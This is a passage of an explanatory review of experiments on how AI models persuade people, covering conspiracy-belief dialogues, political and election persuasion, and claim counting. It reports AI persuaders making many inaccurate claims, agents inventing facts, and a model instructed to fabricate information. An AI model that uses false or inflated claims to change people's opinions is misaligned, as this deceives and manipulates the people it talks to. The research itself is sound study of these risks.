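| Smoking ban | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |

Neither difference between AI and human authors is statistically significant. If looking better informed helps, something in the human messages made up for it.

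Bai and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine how readers' impressions of the author might explain the messages' persuasiveness. For each impression, such as that the author used facts, they multiplied the difference AI authorship made to it by its association with opinion change. The results favoured the AI messages by 0.40 points for facts and evidence, 0.38 for logical reasoning and 0.28 for lower anger. They favoured the human messages by 0.72 points for originality and 0.60 for uniqueness. The AI and human messages may therefore have been about equally persuasive for different reasons.

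The evidence that these impressions persuaded readers is weak, because Bai and colleagues assigned the messages at random but could not assign the impressions. Readers who have just been persuaded to support a smoking ban may describe its advocate as well informed because they now agree. Bai and colleagues warn that such analyses provide limited evidence about causes. A reader who finds an author logical will probably also find that author factual, so the contributions of these overlapping impressions cannot be added together.

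A word-counting program gave the human messages an average authenticity score of 30.0 and the AI messages 7.5, a gap that largely fits how rarely the AI wrote "I". Readers of the same messages noticed no such difference. Automatic labels for social wording, including those for trust and status, may also pick up differences that do not matter to readers.

### What a persuasive agent knows

Another way to study factual support is to change the information a model has before it writes. In the knowledge-based persuasion model, an AI agent's knowledge affects how it argues, which affects what people think of the agent and its messages, which in turn affects whether they follow its advice. "Knowledge" here means the information available to the agent from its instructions or training, rather than the facts in a message. It covers the agent's own role and personality, the user, and the context,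 such as the subject under discussion.

In *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-3.5 played a robot that encourages an elderly patient to go to physiotherapy. Twenty-seven people read five versions of the conversation and rated whether each of the robot's messages would have convinced them in the patient's position. The patient's lines, which ranged from "I am not in the mood" to a complaint of feeling as if they had the flu, were the same in every version.

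In one version, the researchers gave the agent the time of day and a long list of the benefits of physiotherapy, such as pain relief and better mobility. This did not significantly raise its rated persuasiveness, probably because the model could already cite the benefits without the list. It cited them in 13 of the 14 conversations the researchers generated, with or without the list, so the experiment compared more detailed facts with less detailed ones.

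Instructions to be assertive and expressive raised the ratings. Perceived assertiveness was the best predictor of persuasiveness, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74, so messages rated one standard deviation more assertive were about three-quarters of a standard deviation more persuasive. Part of this relationship may come from the questions themselves, because one of the four assertiveness items asked whether the message was motivating. In a conversation about motivation, that is close to asking whether the message was persuasive.

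Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues also report that information about the patient's age and former job made the agent more persuasive by making it seem more assertive and expressive. This indirect effect was 0.12, but the direct effect was −0.06, so the total was about 0.06, no higher than the total for the list of benefits. The study's 675 ratings cover only five conversations, so a single well-worded reply in one of them could account for a difference between conditions.

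The same research group tested the model on people who talked to the agent themselves. In *Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026), 113 participants divided imaginary resources among three options, such as six weekly training hours among cardio, strength and flexibility. An agent called Charlie, running on GPT-4o-mini, then argued for whichever option had received the least. Participants rated the agent and its messages, then could change their allocation. The study measured success as the increase in the promoted option divided by the largest possible increase. Someone who raised flexibility training from one of the six hours to two would score 1/5, or 20%.

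| What the agent had been given | Average shift towards its advice |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 6.4% |
| Details of the options (context) | 9.3% |
| An assertive, outgoing personality | 10.3% |
| Information about the user | 11.0% |

The details of the options, such as the contents of each training plan, were facts the model could not have known on its own. Charlie gave specific arguments in 85% of its messages when it had these details and in 59% when it did not. The details also improved people's opinion of the agent, and people with a better opinion of it rated its messages more highly and moved more of their resources. But the overall effect of the details on how much people moved was only just significant (p = 0.046), and it lost significance (p = 0.054) when the researchers dropped the questions about Charlie's body language. Some agents without the details invented facts,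 including growth forecasts for fictional companies.

All participants talked to some version of Charlie. Because the agent always promoted the least popular option, some of the movement towards it might have happened anyway when people reconsidered their choice. This does not bias the comparison between versions, but it means 6.4% is not the effect of talking to the basic agent.

The researchers also coded 72 of the conversations by hand. Charlie's compliments were associated with larger shifts and better ratings of its messages. Expressions of understanding, which resemble the trust markers common in AI replies on ChangeMyView, were associated with lower ratings. Both patterns may reflect how the user was already responding to the advice. The code for compliments included agreeing with the user's choices, and an agent is more likely to write "That sounds like a great plan!" when the user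 is starting to accept its advice, and to express understanding when the user objects. Generic arguments, such as a bare appeal to diversify, were also associated with lower ratings. They had no detectable association with the shift, but this analysis included only 24 people and could have missed a modest one.

### Do ratings predict changes of opinion?

People who rate a message as more persuasive tend to agree with it more. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes across 40 results, after correcting for measurement error. *Knowledge is power?* compared each participant's conversations and found that, on average, participants shifted more after those whose messages they had rated more highly.

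Such correlations do not justify choosing messages by their ratings. Correlations across people show which people agree more, but choosing between two messages requires knowing which one has the larger effect. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that six residents are each randomly assigned to read one of two messages in favour of the lower speed limit.

| Message | Ratings of the message (0–10) | Support for the lower limit afterwards (0–100) |
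|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 9 (average 7) | 40, 60, 80 (average 60) |
| B | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 50, 70, 90 (average 70) |

Among the readers of each message, those who rated it higher also support the limit more, and the correlation across all six people is 0.83. But message B produces more support than message A despite its lower ratings, so choosing by ratings would mean picking the less persuasive message.

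A correlation like this can arise even if neither message has any effect. A resident who already wanted a limit of 30 is likely to call the message convincing and to support the limit afterwards, while a resident who enjoys driving at 50 is likely to do neither. Researchers have found many such patterns in studies of health campaigns. For example, smokers who already want to quit rate anti-smoking advertisements as more effective than committed smokers do.

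In 151 pairs of messages that researchers had both rated and tested, the higher-rated message was more effective only 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between a message's rank in ratings and its rank in effectiveness was close to zero, at about −0.05. These studies date from 2018 or earlier, before language models wrote persuasive messages of this quality. The 58% figure is also compatible with ratings being slightly informative. If the pairs are treated as independent, the true rate could be as high as about 65%, though ratings would then still favor the less effective message about a third of the time.

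Defenders of ratings cite the correlations across people and evidence about whether the judgement or the persuasion comes first. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports that in two datasets on fear appeals, each with about 200 people, a model in which the judgement leads to persuasion fitted better than the reverse. This would answer the worry that people call a message convincing only because it has already convinced them. It would not show that message A in the example is more persuasive, because a judgement can contribute to each person's opinion while other features of the messages determine which one persuades more on average.

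Bai and colleagues also tested human judgement of AI-written texts more directly. In the smoking experiment, 300 people each read five AI messages and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. Over both experiments, readers of the chosen messages moved 0.94 points further than readers of unselected ones (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). A typical message moved readers only two to four points, so a gain of nearly one point would be worthwhile. But the true gain may be zero, and the people who chose the messages in the smoking experiment all leaned towards the ban, so they may have picked ones that appealed to supporters.

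Ratings of persuasiveness may also mislead when messages are tailored to the reader. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged political advertisements matched to a personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. They also describe an experiment that measured opinions, in which tailored messages from GPT-4 were not necessarily more effective than good generic messages. The two kinds of experiment used different messages, so comparing them provides at most weak evidence that ratings mislead.

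Using a language model as the judge does not avoid the problem. Llama-2 favoured the same four dimensions as Breum and colleagues' human judges, but it ranked trust and support above knowledge, which the human judges preferred. A newer model might predict human choices better, but it would then be only about as good as people at recognising a convincing argument, and the evidence from message pairs gives little assurance that arguments chosen this way change minds.

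Measuring people's opinions on the issue is a more promising shortcut than asking them to judge the message. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of the versions was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A researcher who wants to know whether facts or praise work better could therefore randomly assign people to see one version or the other, then compare the two groups' opinions of the speed limit.

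## Adding and removing facts in conversations with AI

Psychologists commonly think that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, so counterevidence would have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the counterevidence in earlier studies had been too general. People who share a theory often believe it for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address any of them. A language model can respond to the specific reasons each person gives.

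Costello and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group, and both groups talked with the model. In the treatment group, the researchers told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was wrong. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the statement again.

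| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief, treatment group | 21% | 19% |
| Fall in belief, control group | 1% | 3% |
| Persuasive effect | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Most of the treatment group still believed, with only 27% ending below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, argued in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the longings behind such beliefs remain when the beliefs weaken.

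These experiments show that the conversations worked, but they don't show why. The model gave evidence, but it was also polite and responded to what each person had written, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. Any of these could have produced the effect.

### Eight versions of one conversation

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separated these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to one of eight versions, all using GPT-4. The baseline version repeated the 2024 conversation.

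| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants learned beforehand that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | The introduction described the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
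| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the statement before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Abstracted Summary and Belief-First Rating tested whether the effect came from how belief was measured. If the statement being rated mentions a particular piece of evidence, a participant might lower their rating because that evidence is wrong while still believing the theory. Setting out the evidence might also change a person's confidence before the conversation begins. Neither possibility explained the effect.

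Only the No Facts version differed reliably from the baseline. Costello and colleagues estimated that it was 7.2 points less effective after adjusting for participants' initial belief, with a 95% credible interval of 2.8 to 11.4 (given the statistical model, the true difference has a 95% probability of being in this range). An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* called the result without counterevidence a null effect, but the later analysis found a small fall of 3.8 points that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

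That fall can't be read as a persuasive effect, because none of the eight versions was a control group. Costello and colleagues added one in a second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2. The control group talked to the model about firefighters, pets or the medical system, and their belief fell by 1.4 points. If belief drifted by the same amount in the first experiment, the effect was about 2.4 points for the No Facts conversation and about 9.5 for the baseline conversation. Evidence and reasoning would then account for roughly three-quarters of the baseline effect. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples and two models, and the true effect of the No Facts version could be zero.

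The Just-the-Facts version is the most informative about social wording. When the model had to inform rather than persuade, it largely stopped validating participants' feelings and looking for common ground. Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the opening messages. The rapport score was 1.42 standard deviations lower than in the baseline version, and the score for factual rebuttal was about the same. Participants' belief still fell as much as in the baseline.

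This suggests that rapport was unnecessary, but the experiment could only detect large differences. The credible interval is compatible with a loss of up to 3.7 points from removing rapport, about a third of the baseline fall. An effect of two or three points would matter to anyone running a campaign, and this experiment would probably not have detected it. Participants in both versions also read beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", so even those who got the version without rapport had been promised a fair hearing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab that he expected an outright rude model to do worse.

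The second experiment also tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some participants read a single message tailored to the reasons they had given and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. Rapport that builds over several exchanges can therefore explain only a modest part of the result.

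### What a conversation without facts contains

The No Facts instruction excluded reasoning as well as facts. It barred the model from using "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations", or any other persuasion based on reasons. One of the baseline model's arguments was that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. This argument relies mainly on reasoning about how people behave, and the instruction ruled it out along with statistics and citations. The experiment therefore shows the combined contribution of facts and reasoning, but not how much each contributed.

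In this version, the model made only 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it told many more stories and drew more analogies, and in 91% of its opening messages it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Its rapport score was almost identical to the baseline's. Without facts and reasoning, rapport and stories therefore achieved little, at least when they came from a language model.

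Banning facts can also make a conversation strange. Suppose someone believes that NASA faked the moon landing because the flag appears to wave where there is no wind. The baseline model could reply that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. A model that may not use evidence might instead talk about how easily we all come to believe things. The believer could reasonably conclude that the model has no answer and become more confident in the theory. The difference in persuasion between the two versions would then reflect both the benefit of answering the question and the harm of dodging it.

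Costello and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the model to say clearly that the theory was false. But they did not measure whether participants found the model evasive, and their analysis of participants' written explanations leaves out the No Facts version. Leaving out facts might reduce persuasiveness less in other formats, such as a leaflet about the speed limit, because the readers have not asked a question that the leaflet could seem to avoid.

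Participants' explanations in the other versions suggest that facts were persuasive. Those whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly credited the evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. As with the explanations that accompany deltas on ChangeMyView, these accounts may be wrong because people do not always know what changed their minds.

Costello and colleagues also examined whether the content of the model's opening messages in four of the versions was related to how far belief fell. Holding the version and the other strategies constant, a one standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points, and the same increase in citing sources and experts with a further fall of 3.2 points. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had associations close to zero. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between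 versions because participants influenced what the model wrote. A specific, checkable reason for a belief is easy to rebut with facts, and someone who gives one may also be easier to persuade than someone who just distrusts the government.

### Eight instructions for arguing about politics

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can refute it, but political opinions also depend on what people value. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied such opinions in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments used 19 language models and covered 707 political issues. In total, 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom took part 76,977 times.

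Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue, on scales from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a model. The model argued for a position that the researchers had chosen. Participants could leave after two turns and could continue for up to ten, and on average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. For every persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions:

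| Instruction | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
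| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies above |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information instruction moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. The next-best instruction beat the plain one by about 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

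Because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, the difference of more than two points is good evidence that asking for facts makes these models more persuasive. But these models, like Llama-2, also use facts when nobody asks for them, so the difference does not measure the total contribution of facts. The plain instruction already achieved nearly four-fifths of the effect.

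Of the eight strategies, deep canvassing comes closest to testing the effect of respect. Human canvassers developed it for doorstep conversations, in which they listen to a voter without judgement before making their case. It did poorly when language models used it, but this does not show that listening is useless. People probably don't feel flattered when a computer listens to them, as they may when a neighbour does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that strategies of this kind may be at a disadvantage when an AI uses them, for example because people find it less empathic, and they limit their conclusion to the strategies as these models carried them out.

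A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion or political affiliation, added only 0.4 points. This comparison measures only the benefit of having that information at the start, since a model without it could still respond to whatever the participant wrote during the conversation. The small gain therefore does not necessarily conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the researchers thought it important to address each person's own reasons.

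A 200-word message had about two-thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation with the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that conversation is an unusually persuasive format. But a conversation can also include many more facts than a 200-word message, so its advantage may come partly from its content.

### How researchers count claims

Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They had GPT-4o read all 668,823 messages from the persuasive conversations and list every such claim, 466,769 in total.

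Counting claims requires judgement. For example, a message about the speed limit might say, "Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 50 takes nearly three times the braking distance of stopping from 30. A slower street is a kinder street." One reader might count the first sentence as a single claim, while another counts the general rule and the comparison separately. The second sentence contains nothing to check. Both methods give relevant and irrelevant facts equal weight.

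Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's count therefore distinguishes messages with many claims from messages with few. But the correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4o always found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers, so it does not show that the counts match. The test messages all came from one version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to spread evenly between zero and ten claims. A high correlation is easier to reach in such a sample than among messages that mostly contain one or two claims.

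Counts from different studies can't be compared directly either. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract claims and found an average of 26 in a baseline conspiracy conversation, where the model wrote only three messages. The political conversations averaged 5.6 claims. The conspiracy conversations probably contained more facts, but part of the gap may come from how the two teams defined and extracted claims.

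With these counts, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average claim density and average final opinion for each instruction in each of four sets of conversations, which gives 32 pairs of averages. A line fitted to these pairs rises by 0.30 points for each additional claim, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.38. The correlation is 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be very weak or almost perfectly linear.

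### Does each extra claim persuade?

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, so the line does not show that ten more claims would produce three more points of persuasion. An instruction changes many things about a conversation at once. A model that follows the deep canvassing instruction spends its first turns asking questions, which leaves less time for factual claims but also for arguments of any kind. The information instruction may make a model sound more expert, or make its messages longer.

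A line with the same slope could arise even if the number of claims had no effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only an answer to their main objection persuades residents to accept a lower speed limit, and that such an answer moves opinion by 10 points.

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Conversations that answer the main objection | Average persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
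| Information | 15 | 80% | 8 points |
| Deep canvassing | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

Instructing the AI to provide information adds ten claims and makes the effect three points larger, a slope of 0.30 points per claim. But adding ten irrelevant facts to every conversation would not change anyone's mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues support the link between claims and persuasion with a different comparison. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among the openly available models, choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15.

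The number of claims and the persuasiveness of the replies both rose. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 additional claims should add only 0.35 points, about 15% of the gain in persuasiveness. The remaining 85% must have another source. The reward model may have picked replies with more relevant facts, better explanations, or a more agreeable tone, but the published comparison does not distinguish between these.

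The Concise version of the conspiracy conversation fits even less well with the idea that more claims persuade more. Telling the AI to be brief halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26 to about 18 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, losing eight or nine claims should have made the conversation about 2.6 points less effective. Costello and colleagues instead estimated that it was 2.7 points more effective, with a credible interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. A loss of 2.6 points lies outside that interval. The comparison is only suggestive, because the topics and counting methods differ, and the first 18 claims may have more effect per claim than the next eight. But it agrees with Costello and colleagues' suggestion that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

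Other results fit better with the idea that more claims make a conversation more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than ten under the others, and it was most persuasive under the information instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, instruction and training. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims, many of them inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about five of the 6.5 additional points.

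Across all conditions in the three experiments, the researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. The share was 75% among models that received their final training from companies such as OpenAI. These associations are strong, but they do not show whether people weighed the claims or were only impressed by how many there were, and someone who reads 25 claims in nine minutes has little time to think about each one.

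A better test would vary the number of claims directly. For example, a model could answer every question that residents ask about the speed limit and add two, six or twelve facts they didn't ask for, keeping the length and tone of its messages the same. If relevance matters more than quantity, six relevant facts should persuade residents at least as well as twelve random ones.

### Canvassing for candidates

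In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before three national votes: the US presidential election in 2024, and Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election in 2025. In each, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do, although many voters' loyalty to a party might make preferences between candidates harder to change with facts. In a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, people's views also shifted meaningfully.

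In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues instructed one version of the AI canvasser not to use factual claims. According to Costello and colleagues, this dramatically reduced its persuasiveness. The result extends the pattern from conspiracy theories and policies to politicians, and it comes from changing the AI's instructions rather than counting its claims.

Here too, the ban may have made the conversation unnatural. A canvasser who can't mention what a candidate has done or promised has little to talk about except character and feelings. The experiment is good evidence that these models depend on facts to make their case, but weaker evidence about what a skilled speaker could achieve without them, since the models may be poor at other kinds of argument.

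The studies are also not fully independent. David Rand co-wrote all four, and Costello and Pennycook also worked on the election study. All four studies used similar conversations in online surveys. A replication by a sceptical team using a different method would add more than another large experiment of the same kind.

### Facts and respect

Research suggests that personal stories work better than facts in conversations between people. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies, including surveys, conversations about guns and comments on YouTube videos about abortion. People had more respect for political opponents who based their views on personal experience, especially experience of harm, than for those who based them on facts. In political disagreements, people also found facts easier to doubt than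 experiences.

These findings are compatible with the AI experiments because respect is a different outcome from agreement. A resident may respect a neighbour who wants a lower speed limit because a car injured her son, and still vote to keep the limit at 50. A language model also has no such experience to describe and can only invent one. The storytelling instruction in the political experiments therefore tested a poor substitute for the experiences that Kubin and colleagues studied.

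Respect may still matter before an argument begins. People in an experiment have agreed to talk, but in ordinary life they can refuse to talk to an opponent, and a personal story may persuade them to listen. An experiment that measures opinion only among people already in the conversation would miss this effect.

### Opinions after the experiment

These studies measured all their persuasive effects by surveying participants right after the conversation. The arguments are still fresh then, nobody has argued the other side, and participants may want to please the researchers. The immediate effect could therefore be a poor predictor of what people will think when they next discuss the issue with friends.

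Follow-up surveys partly address this objection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect in their study remained after more than a month. A mere wish to please would probably not last that long, so some people did change their minds, but most of the political effect had gone. The effect on conspiracy beliefs showed no significant decline over two months, possibly because people rarely hear a refuted claim about the moon landing again, while they keep hearing arguments for both sides in political news.

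The political follow-ups average results across different kinds of conversations, so they do not show whether opinions based on facts last longer than opinions based on stories or courtesy. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that fact-based opinions should last longer if people thought about the facts. Testing this would require comparing the effects of the different instructions a month later.

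Another concern is that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in real political settings. In the conspiracy experiment, telling participants the model's aim made no detectable difference, with a fall of 9.1 points instead of 10.9. This comparison could have detected only a large difference, but it gives no sign that the effect depends on whether people know the model's aim.

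It is harder to dismiss the concern that people outside experiments won't give an AI enough attention to be persuaded. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could have left after two turns for the same fixed payment, and most conversations went on for longer, which suggests some interest. But the participants had signed up to take surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many other people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI, and cite preliminary work suggesting that the most persuasive conditions may be the hardest to achieve outside an experiment. Persuaders might partly solve this problem with shorter exchanges. In the conspiracy experiments, conversations with half as many words were no less effective, and a single tailored message kept most of the effect.

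## Whether the facts have to be true

AI conversations that contain more fact-checkable claims tend to persuade more, but the count includes false claims. For example, an AI might say "six times the braking distance" when the correct figure is "nearly three times". If the false figure persuades people as well as the correct one, factual support works by looking like evidence, but if it persuades them less, people can tell good evidence from bad at least some of the time.

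### Accuracy in the political experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in their political conversations and also checked their accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers treated claims rated above 50 as accurate. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with ratings from the two professional fact-checkers who had also tested the counts. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

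In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, 29.7% of the roughly 22 claims per conversation were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% of the 5.6 claims in an average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation versus 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate claims versus 4.7. People in the most persuasive conversations therefore saw about seven times as many false claims and three times as many true ones, and either increase could explain why they changed their minds more.

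Several things that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims may have helped persuade people, or they may be a by-product of asking for many facts, because a model that has to produce 25 on one topic will run out of good ones.

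Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information instruction (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, which is not statistically significant). But the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40, so the result is weak evidence about how well fabrication works.

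When the researchers compared all the conditions and held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. This suggests that false claims are not more persuasive than true ones, but it leaves open whether they are equally persuasive.

### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all received the information instruction that had worked best in the earlier political experiments.

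The human persuaders had strong incentives. Apart from the ordinary online workers, every group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition | £24 an hour, and about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
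| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research on topics they chose | £30 an hour, and about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours | £30 an hour, and about £10 per conversation | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so the last two columns don't add up to the same total in every row. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

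Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They responded by making about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to about four and a half. The AI averaged about 37. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

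Before coaching, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers also restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way.

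The restriction made the AI's messages shorter and slower as well as reducing the number of facts, so the lost claims are an obvious explanation but not the only possible one. A 50-word limit leaves the AI less room to explain a fact, answer an objection or be polite, and people may lose interest while they wait 90 seconds for a reply. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. They also felt less understood (by 7 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6 points). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues stress that the ratings for information fell furthest, and found that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words.

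The coached debaters' performance is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. They did as well as the restricted AI with well under half as many claims, so they must have chosen better claims, used each one more effectively, or persuaded people in some other way. A regression that includes the restricted AI gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. At an equal number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Without the restricted AI, the estimate was 0.9 points in the AI's favour, which was also not significant.

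### Counting only the accurate claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared the number of claims with the persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with a particular AI model. The number of all claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75). If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have predicted the effect better. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of claims matters, whether or not they are accurate.

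However, there are only thirteen groups, and the difference could come from measurement error. A program that counts accurate claims must find each claim and also classify it as accurate or inaccurate, and mistakes in classification add noise that weakens the relationship. The count of accurate claims could therefore predict persuasion less well than the count of all claims, even if only the accurate claims persuaded people.

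Participants' ratings of how far their partner had "lied or made things up" are more direct evidence. These ratings had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This is unsurprising, since someone who has never read about braking distances cannot tell during a chat whether "three times" or "six times" is right. People may still reject claims that contradict what they know, but few of the false claims in these conversations seem to have contradicted what participants knew.

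If people were mainly impressed by how many claims the AI made and did not weigh its arguments, Petty and Cacioppo's theory implies that the AI's effect should fade quickly. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants stated their opinions again.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
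| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect and about 5% of the human persuaders' effect remained, so there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. But the interval for the human persuaders is wide enough that a quarter of their effect could have remained, so the follow-up cannot show whether people had weighed the AI's claims less carefully.

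### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them.

The persuasive effects of separate claims may simply add up. A resident who learns that a lower speed limit shortens braking distances, reduces noise and makes cycling safer has three reasons to support it, and each may increase her support a little.

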